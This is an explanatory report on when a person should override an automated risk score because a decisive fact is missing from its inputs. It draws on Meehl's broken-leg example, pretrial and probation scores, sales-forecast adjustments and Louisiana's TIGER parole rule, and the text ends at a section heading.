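# When a person should override a score because the decisive fact is not among its inputs

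## What a score sees and what an override is

Courts, hospitals, insurers, banks and child-protection agencies use automated scores to help make many of their decisions about people. A score is a number, category or recommendation that a formula or model computes for one case from a set of facts, called its inputs. The designers choose the inputs in advance and use the same ones for every case, so nothing else about a case can change its score. A person usually makes the decision after seeing the score, and occasionally that person knows something important that is not among the inputs.

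Two hypothetical defendants come before the same judge. Both are 35 and charged with burglary. Each had another case pending when he was arrested, and each has one misdemeanour conviction, one non-violent felony conviction, a past jail sentence and one missed court date in the last two years. Their inputs are the same, so they get the same score. But one of them fell off a roof during the burglary, broke his back and cannot walk. The judge can see his wheelchair, but the formula has no input for whether a defendant can walk.

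The men are made up, but we can score them with a real tool. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score with nine inputs, which Multnomah County in Oregon adopted in 2023 to help decide how closely to monitor people after release. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the points. On the scale for a new arrest, a pending charge adds three points, a past sentence to incarceration adds two, and the misdemeanour, the felony and the missed court date add one each. Both men get eight points out of a possible thirteen, which puts them in the fifth of six risk groups.

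According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes guidance on the PSA, a score suggests how likely an outcome is, based on how other people with the same or similar factors behaved on release. Lovins and Magnuson checked such estimates against 7,077 closed cases. On the PSA's separate scale for missing court, 14.5% of people in the lowest group missed a hearing and drew a warrant for it, compared with 43.2% in the highest. The scores help distinguish people who are more likely to miss court from those who are less likely, but more than half of the people with the highest score never drew such a warrant. If one picks at random a person who missed court and a person who did not, the first has the higher score about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

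A correctly calculated score can therefore be right about a group and wrong about someone in it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, but warned them that such scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. In its example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

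The warning that a score is "only about groups" is correct but easy to overuse. A judge also forecasts by comparing a person with others the judge has seen, so the same objection applies to every prediction. The useful objection is that the judge knows a fact that puts this man in a different and much smaller group, burglars who cannot walk, and the formula has no input for that fact.

An outside fact is one that bears on the outcome and that the person deciding knows, but that is not among the score's inputs. If it is also rare and reliably observed, and makes the prediction plainly wrong, this is a broken-leg case, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Whether a fact qualifies depends on the outcome in question. A broken back makes another rooftop burglary very unlikely, but it may well make a missed hearing more likely if nobody arranges transport.

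### Five reasons to depart from a score

An override is a decision that departs from what the score recommends. People override a score for at least five reasons: they know a relevant fact that is not among its inputs, someone recorded an input wrongly, the score predicts something other than what the decision is for, they have a different tolerance for risk, or they have a hunch. This report covers only the first reason, but readers need to distinguish it from the other four because in practice people call all five overrides.

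*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents an economic model that splits the information about a case into three parts: one that person and machine share, one that only the machine has, such as patterns from a large body of past data, and one that only the person has, such as properties visible only in the room. The outside fact belongs to the third part. Because each side has information the other lacks, the two together could in principle do better than either alone, though in practice the person still has to give the outside fact its proper weight.

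A wrongly recorded input is a more ordinary problem. Kentucky's 2011 pretrial score, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), ran to 24 points, seven of them for whether the defendant already had a case pending. A clerk who ticked that box by mistake would turn a 7, near the bottom of the moderate band, into a 14, which counted as high risk. Software can introduce the same kind of error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for which faulty database queries returned zeros in place of the true values. The remedy for a wrong input is to correct the record and run the formula again, which doesn't require anyone to claim to know better than the formula.

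A score predicts one target, but the decision often serves several purposes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that sentencing has multiple purposes and only some of them concern reoffending. A judge who gives a low-risk defendant a long sentence because the crime was grave is not disputing the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about hotline workers, who may trust the tool's estimate of risk and still decide on other grounds, such as a recent investigation of the same family. An outside observer would find it hard to tell such an override from one based on private knowledge, which is presumably why *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models the decision-maker's unseen information and possibly different objectives separately.

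Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court but disagree about whether 30% is too much, because they differ in their tolerance for risk. Kentucky provides unusually good evidence that this tolerance matters. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method stayed the same, but judges set no money bail 50% more often for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. The economist Alex Albright, whose study McKay reports, interprets this as a response to a change in who would be blamed for a mistake. If a released defendant went on to commit a crime, the legislature would now share the blame.

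The remaining basis for an override is a hunch, a feeling about the case that the officer cannot tie to a specific fact. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to drug use belongs in this category too, because that officer has an opinion about the formula but no new information about the person. Some hunches surely track something real that the officer cannot put into words, but nobody else can check whether a particular hunch does.

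Records of overrides tend to group all of these together. Federal probation officers in the United States use a score with 15 inputs, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to sort people into four levels of supervision, and they may override the level it assigns. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found overrides in 10.6% of 259,571 assessments. About half of these followed standing policies, chiefly one on people with convictions for sex offences. The other half were "discretionary", and for those the officer had to write down a justification. More than half of the written reasons, among them drug problems and criminal history, named things that the score already measures, so the officer was counting them twice. Others mentioned location monitoring or the collection of fines, which mean more work for the officer but are of little use in predicting a new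 arrest. The two categories also overlapped. In an earlier sample from the same system, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found that 45% of 3,121 "discretionary" overrides gave a reason that belonged under one of the policies.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A person who has a decisive outside fact may still fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or its lack of a warning, despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver sees no light on the blind-spot warning, changes lanes without looking round and hits a motorcycle. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a driver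 follows the satnav past a visible "road closed" sign and into a flooded lane.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools as well, including in medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions the bias by name and obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. Being aware of the bias does not, however, give an overseer any facts about the case.

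Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a system's output even where it is more accurate than their own judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the everyday example of a driver who abandons the usual route on a guess about traffic, arrives 20 minutes late and shrugs it off. If a traffic-sensitive GPS had made the same mistake, the driver might well stop trusting it.

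Their experiments support this. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer whose job was to forecast how well real business students had done, using eight facts from each application. A statistical model made forecasts from the same eight facts. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus pay. The model's forecasts were more accurate, yet across the five studies people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. These participants had no facts that the model lacked, so extra knowledge can't explain why they preferred their own judgment.

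Different lines of research have studied the two failings, which may explain why each can look like the whole problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly looked at cockpits and diagnosis, where the truth can in principle be found, while research on aversion has mostly looked at forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster makes mistakes. In the forecasting cases, "the score was wrong last week" is a poor reason to override it today, but "this man cannot walk" is a good one. If a log records only the override, a reader can't tell which reason was behind it.

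### Who may override, and at what cost

Institutions differ greatly in how freely they let people act on facts the score leaves out. McKay reports Albright's four-step scale: no algorithm, predictions alone, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. The scale measures how much the algorithm influences the decision. For overrides, it also helps to ask what a person must do or risk to depart from the score.

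At the strictest, no one may override the score, as with a parole score in Louisiana. In a second arrangement, overrides are formally allowed but bring a penalty, such as a reprimand or a lost job. An insurer's case managers face this kind of pressure when they are told to keep patients' nursing-home stays close to a predicted length. A third arrangement requires approval. Federal probation officers need a supervisor to sign off on a change of level, and a call worker in Allegheny County needs a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigation if its score for removal from the home is 18 or more out of 20. Finally, people may be free to override the score, as Kentucky's judges were when they could ignore the recommendation on bail.

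A stricter rule does not necessarily reduce discretion. Cohen and colleagues think federal overrides do more harm than good but advise against banning them, partly because officers who could not override might adjust the inputs until the formula produced the level they wanted. That would be worse than an open override, because the record would contain a false input and no sign of disagreement.

### Why the override rate says so little

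The override rate is the share of recommendations that people depart from. It is easy to count, but it doesn't measure whether people override the right cases. Suppose two officers each have 100 cases, ten of which contain a decisive fact that is not among the score's inputs. If one officer overrides exactly those ten and the other overrides ten different cases, both have an override rate of 10%.

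Wisconsin's corrections department, in guidance that the Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes, expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the score is not sensitive to. Cohen and colleagues cite advice from the developers of such instruments to keep the override rate below 10%, or even below 2 to 3%, and add that nobody has worked out the best rate. A very low rate might mean that the score is excellent, or that staff have stopped checking it or are afraid to object. A high rate can also have several explanations. In Canada's federal prisons, according to the Correctional Service of Canada, more than half of the women who completed a rehabilitation programme had not met the score's criteria for it and got in through an override. Staff might have been ignoring the score, or the criteria might have suited women badly. The service sensibly studied the reasons.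 *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise recommends reviewing individual cases as well as counting corrections.

Outcomes are more informative than rates, but they also need careful interpretation. Among the federal probationers with an override, the original risk levels predicted new arrests moderately well, scoring 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The levels that officers assigned scored only 0.56. Much of that drop came from the policy on sex offences, which put nearly everyone it covered into the top level and so made it impossible to rank them by risk. For discretionary overrides alone, the drop was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63.

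Another problem is that nearly all these overrides led to closer supervision, which might itself prevent arrests. If an officer spotted a real danger and prevented it, the data would show a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the old and new levels. That cannot settle the question, because the same people with the same arrests were sorted in two ways, so the overall rate had to be the same.

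Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, come closer to an answer with parole officers in Georgia. They use the random assignment of officers to parolees whose scores lie near a boundary between supervision levels, which helps separate the effect of an override from the kind of person who receives one. They found that moving people up a level consistently reduced reoffending. This is evidence that the extra supervision worked, but it might have worked just as well on parolees whom the officers did not move up.

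## Meehl's broken leg: when a known fact should beat a formula

The broken-leg case takes its name from an example in Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a table of past behaviour shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Grove and Meehl (1996) repeat the example in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, where the professor is in a hip cast and his usual chance of going is 0.84. In either version, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula and expect him to stay at home.

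The formula has no input for broken legs because they are rare. Its designers cannot include every possible mishap, since even ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Grove and Meehl argue that rare facts still matter, both because each matters to the person concerned and because many different rare facts may together affect a sizeable share of cases.

They also explain why the example is so convincing. Anyone can check that a man is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that a hip cast limits his movement, even if they know nothing about cinemas. Most of the special circumstances that parole boards and admissions committees notice are harder to check, and their effects are harder to predict. For example, a board that hears that a prisoner has made peace with his family can't be sure that this is true, or that it will keep him out of trouble.

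In his 1957 paper "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", Meehl answered that we mostly have to use our heads because nobody has built a formula. If there is one and our judgment differs from it, he would go with our judgment when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

Designers can sometimes make the override unnecessary by adding what Meehl called "stop items", inputs weighted so heavily that they outweigh all the others. A formula for predicting whether someone will go to the cinema might add up points for age, occupation and past habits, to a maximum of 20. If it also subtracts 100 for "cannot leave the house", the total will be negative whatever the other inputs are. But somebody has to think of each stop item beforehand, and a formula with one for immobility would still not account for a fire at the cinema.

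### How strong the fact has to be

Some arithmetic helps to separate a broken leg from a lesser excuse. Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. To take a new fact into account, one multiplies:

new odds = the score's odds × the likelihood ratio of the fact

The likelihood ratio is how common the fact is among people who go to the cinema, divided by how common it is among people who stay in. Everyone in both groups should have the same score.

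Suppose that of 100,000 people with a score of 0.9, 90,000 go out and 10,000 stay in, and that 1 of those who go out and 100 of those who stay in have a broken leg. The likelihood ratio for a broken leg is 1/90,000 divided by 1/100, which is 1/900. This lowers the odds of going out from 9 to 0.01, a probability of about 1%. The counts give the same answer, because only 1 of the 101 people with broken legs goes out.

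Suppose the professor only has a cold, and that colds are half as common among people who go to the cinema as among people who stay in. The ratio is 1/2, so the odds fall to 4.5 and the probability to 82%. The cold is relevant to the outcome and is not among the inputs, but it should not change our prediction if we predict "cinema" whenever the probability is above 50%.

At that threshold, a fact reverses the prediction only if its ratio is below 1/9. The fact must be stronger when the score is more confident, so at a score of 0.99 the ratio must be below 1/99. At 0.6, any ratio below 2/3 is enough, but a fact that only just reverses the prediction leaves the two outcomes almost equally likely, so the override gains very little. The required ratio also depends on the threshold. A friend who has to drive for an hour to meet the professor might want to be 80% sure of finding him there, which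 means odds of 4. The friend should then call off the trip for any fact with a ratio below 4/9, and the cold's ratio is slightly above that.

A sound override therefore needs a fact that is strongly tied to the outcome and that the observer is unlikely to be mistaken about. Suppose we hear about the leg through office gossip, which includes every real fracture but also a false one for 0.5% of people, whether they go out or not. Reports of broken legs now concern about 1.5% of the people who stay in and 0.5% of those who go. That makes the ratio about 1/3 and leaves the chance of a cinema trip at 75%.

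The inputs also must not already reflect the fact. For example, a formula might have an input for back pain. Without that input, the professor would score 0.99, or odds of 99. His bad back has a ratio of 1/11, which lowers the odds to 9 and the score to 0.9. If an observer sees him wince and applies the same 1/11 again, the odds drop to 0.82 and the probability to 45%, so the observer wrongly predicts a night at home. The federal probation officers who justified overrides by citing criminal history, which their score already measured, made this mistake. The mistake is harder to spot when the new fact is not an input but usually accompanies one.

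Nobody knows the exact ratio in practice, but with a score of 0.9 it is still useful to ask whether the fact is nine times as common among people for whom the prediction is wrong as among those for whom it is right. A leg cast obviously is, but most interview impressions that contradict the score are not.

### How people have fared against formulas

The evidence that Meehl collected made him doubt that people make better predictions than formulas, even if people often know things that the formulas leave out.

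One of the earliest comparisons, from 1928, concerned parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors in a man's record were favourable. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quote the results from Meehl's book. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also skip men they were unsure about, while the count covered everyone.

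Theodore Sarbin's study of students is a more direct test of whether outside facts help. Counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 freshmen, and a clerk did the same using an equation with only two inputs, high-school rank and an aptitude-test score. The counsellors had both of those, several more tests, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. The extra information did not visibly improve their predictions. For women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, against 0.70 for the equation (1 would be perfect). For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45.

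In his book, Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the people or better. Grove and Meehl later removed the exception because a statistical error had inflated its result, and it should have counted as a tie.

They also summarised a much larger review, led by Grove, of studies published in English since the 1920s. Each study compared at least one human prediction with at least one mechanical prediction of the same people's health or behaviour. The human predictors had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. Grove found 136 studies, took the median difference in accuracy within each, and counted one method as better only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, roughly 60% correct against 50%. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, people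 were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The eight studies that favoured people had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to people's accuracy.

Grove and Meehl conclude from this that the special circumstances clinicians cite are not usually genuine broken legs. If they were, clinicians would be more accurate overall than formulas. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a clinician who departs from it in 20 of the 100 is right in 66 overall. The clinician must have been right in eight of those 20 and wrong in twelve.

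This is a good argument against trusting disagreements in general, but it is weaker against true broken-leg overrides, as Grove and Meehl admit. Many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician weighs the ordinary facts badly, or weighs them differently from one day to the next. Four of the 20 departures might have been real broken legs, with the clinician right about all four but only four of the other 16. Preventing the four good overrides would then cut the total from 66 to 62 without preventing any of the bad ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

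The review also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. That was fair for comparing two methods that each predict every case. But someone who follows the score except when a patient arrives in a cast isn't using a separate method for every case, so the formulas' 64 wins are little evidence of how well that person would do.

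Extra information also seems to have helped in some cases. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an intensive-care specialist who predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score for severity of illness. The specialist had examined the patients and may have noticed useful signs that the score left out. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than such judgement did. Dawes and colleagues want designers to add the facts that clinicians believe matter to models more often, and test whether they improve the predictions.

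### Averages and unique people

A common objection is that each person is unique. In his book, Meehl quotes a forceful version from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, any one of them does not have an 80% chance of doing so. Whether he will reoffend is already certain, and we could predict it if we knew all the causes.

Grove and Meehl reply with the example of asking a doctor how often an operation kills the patient and being told that statistics are irrelevant because you are unique. Nobody would accept that answer. Or suppose a dictator makes you play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver that has one live round and a revolver that has five. It would be mad to say that the choice doesn't matter because you will play only once. Allport may be right that full knowledge would settle the case, but neither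 the doctor nor the player has it. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, concludes that nobody has significantly improved on his defence of using group figures for individuals.

Uniqueness raises one difficulty because a person belongs to many groups at once. Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself, then 75, as the example. His chance of dying within a year rises if we include his damaged heart valve, falls if we add his daily five-mile walk, and rises again if we add his enlarged heart chamber. Each figure is correct for its group. Narrower groups fit him better but contain fewer people to count. The professor with the broken leg belongs to a group so narrow that nobody has counted it, and we can predict what he will do without a count only because we know so much about broken legs.

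Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the scoring "rigged" the contest. A method that may use only certain inputs must make the same prediction for everyone who shares them, and the prediction with the best average score depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. Under one common scoring rule, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is exactly that rate. So once we agree to judge predictions by their average score, statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition".

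I think "almost" matters more than that phrase suggests, because the proof is about the best possible rule, worked out with the outcomes already known.

A real formula has to estimate those rates from past cases, and many of the formulas in Meehl's early studies were crude tallies. Their success despite this is a finding about people, not something true by definition.

The proof also assumes that the person and the formula have the same information, which isn't true in the broken-leg case. Meehl's answer was that when a clinician says "this one is different", we can record that claim and every later one, and count how often the clinician turns out to be right. This is why his book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht would rather not give the actuary the final word, because doctors and judges often consider benefits to a person that don't show up in any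 average. That is a reason to argue about what a decision is for, but it doesn't make a doubtful fact any better at predicting an outcome.

### Why people see too many broken legs

Dawes and colleagues think hindsight is a large part of the problem. Once we know an outcome, we can nearly always find something earlier that seems to explain it. When a parolee reoffends, we remember that he had fallen in with old friends. We don't think of the parolees who met old friends and stayed out of trouble, because nothing happened to bring them to mind. Explaining an outcome therefore feels like being able to predict it, although explaining is much easier.

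Feedback could correct this, but clinicians seldom get much. Few psychologists check years later how their clients' lives turned out, and those who rely on memory tend to recall having been right. Grove and Meehl add that people remember the cases where overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake and forget those where it would have caused one.

A fact that seems exceptional may also be common. Robyn Dawes tested this on colleagues who selected graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He told them they would see only applicants above a cut-off based on grades and test scores, but he secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a particular strength that those numbers missed. The committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Their strengths were real, but for each of them there was an applicant above the cut-off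 with a comparable strength, so the strengths did not make up for the lower scores.

### What happens when people get a formula and a cue

In experiments, people who see a formula's answer and can change it have mostly done worse than the formula. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award. They knew that choosing the player from the higher-placed team would be right 70% of the time, but both baseball experts and novices did worse than if they had always followed that rule. The experts did worse than the novices, even though they were more likely to remember who had won, apparently because they used the rule less. In an earlier study of student grades, which Rufus Pollock quotes from Meehl's book, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline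 significant.

Sales forecasting is a better test of outside facts, because experimenters can choose whether to supply one. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) summarises this work. People with no extra information often adjust a statistical forecast anyway, because they see patterns in random ups and downs. In one experiment they kept doing so while a display showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and losing them money. When people know about a coming event that is missing from the forecast, such as a sales promotion, their adjustments usually help, provided that the information is reliable and the effect is large enough to stand out from random variation. The arithmetic gives much the same conditions.

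### Sales planners and their adjustments

Fildes and colleagues also studied overrides in practice, at three manufacturers and a retailer. Software forecast sales of each product, and planners could change the forecast if they knew, for instance, that a promotion or a price rise was coming. Researchers could then compare both forecasts with actual sales. This is a big advantage over studying bail decisions, where no one finds out what a detained defendant would have done on release.

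The final study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covered more than 60,000 forecasts. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. The 2006 version gives detailed figures for the manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and a "large" adjustment is one above the median size for its company and direction.

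| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Small adjustments in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large adjustments in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Upward adjustments improved the median error but worsened the average, which suggests that some very bad adjustments accounted for much of the increase. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism. Planners expected too much of their promotions, and enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged them. Planners were more realistic when the news was bad.

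The manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points across all the forecasts that planners adjusted. Fildes and Goodwin say the reduction would have been over 20 points if planners had made only downward adjustments. That comparison overstates the benefit of banning upward adjustments, because the larger figure is an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the reduction would have been about nine points, which is still more than double the actual one.

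Upward adjustments doubled the retailer's average error, from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough on all but the busiest days, rather than the most likely sales, and they called that number a forecast too. Some of what looked like bad judgement came from this difference in aim.

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments do better than small ones because planners make them only when they have a good reason, since senior managers will notice a big change that goes wrong. They think many small changes just show that somebody has looked at the forecast. This fits Meehl's advice to save overrides for clear cases, but the size of an adjustment is only an indirect sign of what the planner knew. None of the companies kept effective records of why planners had changed a forecast, so the researchers could not check which large adjustments rested on a known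 event.

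## Louisiana parole: a risk score that no one may override

The sales planners were free to change a forecast. Louisiana's parole board, which decides whether prisoners may serve the rest of a sentence under supervision outside prison, lost that freedom in 2024. It can now grant parole only to prisoners whom a computerised score rates a low risk of reoffending, whatever else its members know about them.

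Calvin Alexander expected to appear before the parole board in September 2024. He was about 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. ProPublica, which covered his case with Verite News of New Orleans, reported that he had a clean disciplinary record and had learned a trade, taken anger-management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him by letter that he was no longer eligible, because the state's scoring tool, TIGER, had rated him a moderate risk.

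Part of the reason was that Alexander had broken the terms of an earlier parole, for a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew. Past parole violations weigh heavily in a TIGER score.

In 2021 the board had heard from Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, he had lost parole twice before, and guards had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole.

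The outside facts in these two cases differ in quality. Allen offered evidence that he had changed, the kind Grove and Meehl distrusted, whereas anyone could see Alexander's wheelchair. Allen's success doesn't prove that TIGER was wrong about him, since a moderate rating allows for many people who never reoffend.

### What goes into a TIGER score

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, an attorney who teaches there, developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they had 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after release from Louisiana's prisons. The previous tool used 13 questions, was 62% accurate and rated most prisoners a medium risk. LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, and TIGER placed most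 prisoners on the low-risk side.

Between 42% and 47% of parolees were returning to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 53% to 58% of the time. If accuracy here means the share of correct predictions, the old tool was barely better than that, and TIGER was a real improvement but could still be wrong about one person in five.

Tim Reling, who worked on later versions, tested them by ten-fold cross-validation. He divided the records into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine and checked it on the tenth, then repeated this until he had checked it on every part. This is a good test of how well a formula works on average. But presumably very few of those 100,000 people were nearly blind and in wheelchairs, so a formula could pass the test and still be wrong about everyone who was.

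ProPublica names five inputs: the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Neither health nor current age is among them, but ProPublica describes these as "most of" the factors, so current age might have some weight. If it does, a board member who treated Alexander's age, 70, as a further reason for release would be counting it twice, but his blindness would still be a fact the score leaves out. The full specification is in a corrections department regulation, and the department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool.

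Nothing that prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves improves the score. Misconduct may make it worse, since ProPublica attributes Allen's rating partly to his write-ups. The economist Megan Stevenson also objects to the use of work history, because people from poor areas had fewer job opportunities and so have less chance of parole.

### From planning classes to cancelling hearings

Nordyke told ProPublica that TIGER was meant to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training. He used a favourable score to help a client, Andrew Hundley, win parole in 2016. When the department adopted TIGER across the state in 2018, it gave the scores to the parole board. The developers also hoped that the board would release more low-risk people, and they did not intend the score to keep anyone from getting a hearing.

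At the time of Allen's hearing, the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2020) listed the score as one of eight factors, along with the crime, the prisoner's physical condition, conduct in prison and support outside. Members weighed these factors differently. Tony Marabella, a former judge, gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and courses. Others already treated the score as a veto and would not parole anyone with a moderate or high rating.

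Under the old law, a prisoner needed a low risk rating to win parole by majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone without one. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which Governor Jeff Landry signed that March, removed that exception by requiring both a unanimous vote and a low rating. The law does not bar hearings for prisoners with higher ratings, but those hearings can no longer end in release, and the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

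The rule prevents the board from releasing a moderate-risk prisoner because of facts outside the score, but the board may still refuse a low-risk prisoner for any reason. In August 2025 it considered Ray Soileau, who was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. ProPublica reported that his mother, who has one leg, begged the board to send him home to help her, and that the assistant chief of the police force he had fought supported her. Four members voted to release him, but the fifth thought he was a danger to his family, and that one vote was enough to keep him in prison.

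In the September 2024 revision of *Parole Decisions*, the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole still promises to consider "each case's unique factors and variables", but it can no longer do so for prisoners in Alexander's position.

### Why so few people now get parole

The board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years as governor, compared with 858 in the two years before. It held 714 hearings, down from 1,785. At the old rate of granting parole, those 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so the fall reflects both fewer hearings and a higher rate of refusal.

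The score is only one reason for the missing hearings. Prisoners must now go three years, instead of one, without a major disciplinary offence, and many must wait longer to try again after a refusal. The requirement for a unanimous vote makes refusals more likely, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members, two of whom vote for release in only about 21% of cases. The legislature also abolished parole for nearly all crimes committed from August 2024, but few of those prisoners would have been due for parole yet.

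Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, explains the decline differently. He says reforms in 2017 made more people eligible, and numbers fell once the board had released them. The official counts, which differ somewhat from ProPublica's, partly support him. *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections, 2026) gives 626 parole releases in 2019 and 314 in 2021. But the number then levelled off, with 388 in 2022 and 342 in 2023, before dropping to 120 in 2024. If the board had already released the newly eligible people by 2021, his explanation does little to account for a fall of almost two-thirds in 2024.

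### Is Alexander's disability a broken leg?

Alexander's disability might not stop him from selling drugs, and it does not stop him from drinking in breach of parole, which is how he failed last time. His case is therefore less clear-cut than that of a professor in a hip cast. But the disability only has to lower his risk from moderate to low, rather than make a return to prison almost impossible, so a fact with a much weaker likelihood ratio than a broken leg's could be enough.

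His age probably lowers his risk too. Criminologists have long found that people commit fewer crimes as they grow old, and figures from Louisiana fit this. Nordyke said that none of the second-degree murderers released over the 15 years of data came back to prison. The Louisiana Parole Project, which helps people who have often spent decades in prison, reports that fewer than 2% of its clients return. But those people had been selected for release or help, and their crimes were mostly unlike Alexander's. Nordyke even said he would rather have a second-degree murderer for a neighbour than a drug user. The figures also don't isolate the effect of disability. On this evidence Alexander's risk is probably lower than his rating implies, but a board would have wanted to ask him more at a hearing, such as how much he can do unaided and whether he still uses drugs.

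We also do not know how good the board was at such judgements. Landry blamed early release for violent crime, but within five years 22.2% of people released on parole had reoffended, compared with 40.3% of those released at the end of their sentences. However, the board had picked the people it thought safest, and parole officers then supervised them, so the gap does not show whether members were right when they disagreed with TIGER. A better test would compare the moderate-risk prisoners whom the board paroled before 2024 with other moderate-risk prisoners who left prison at the same age.

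### The arguments from efficiency and the Constitution

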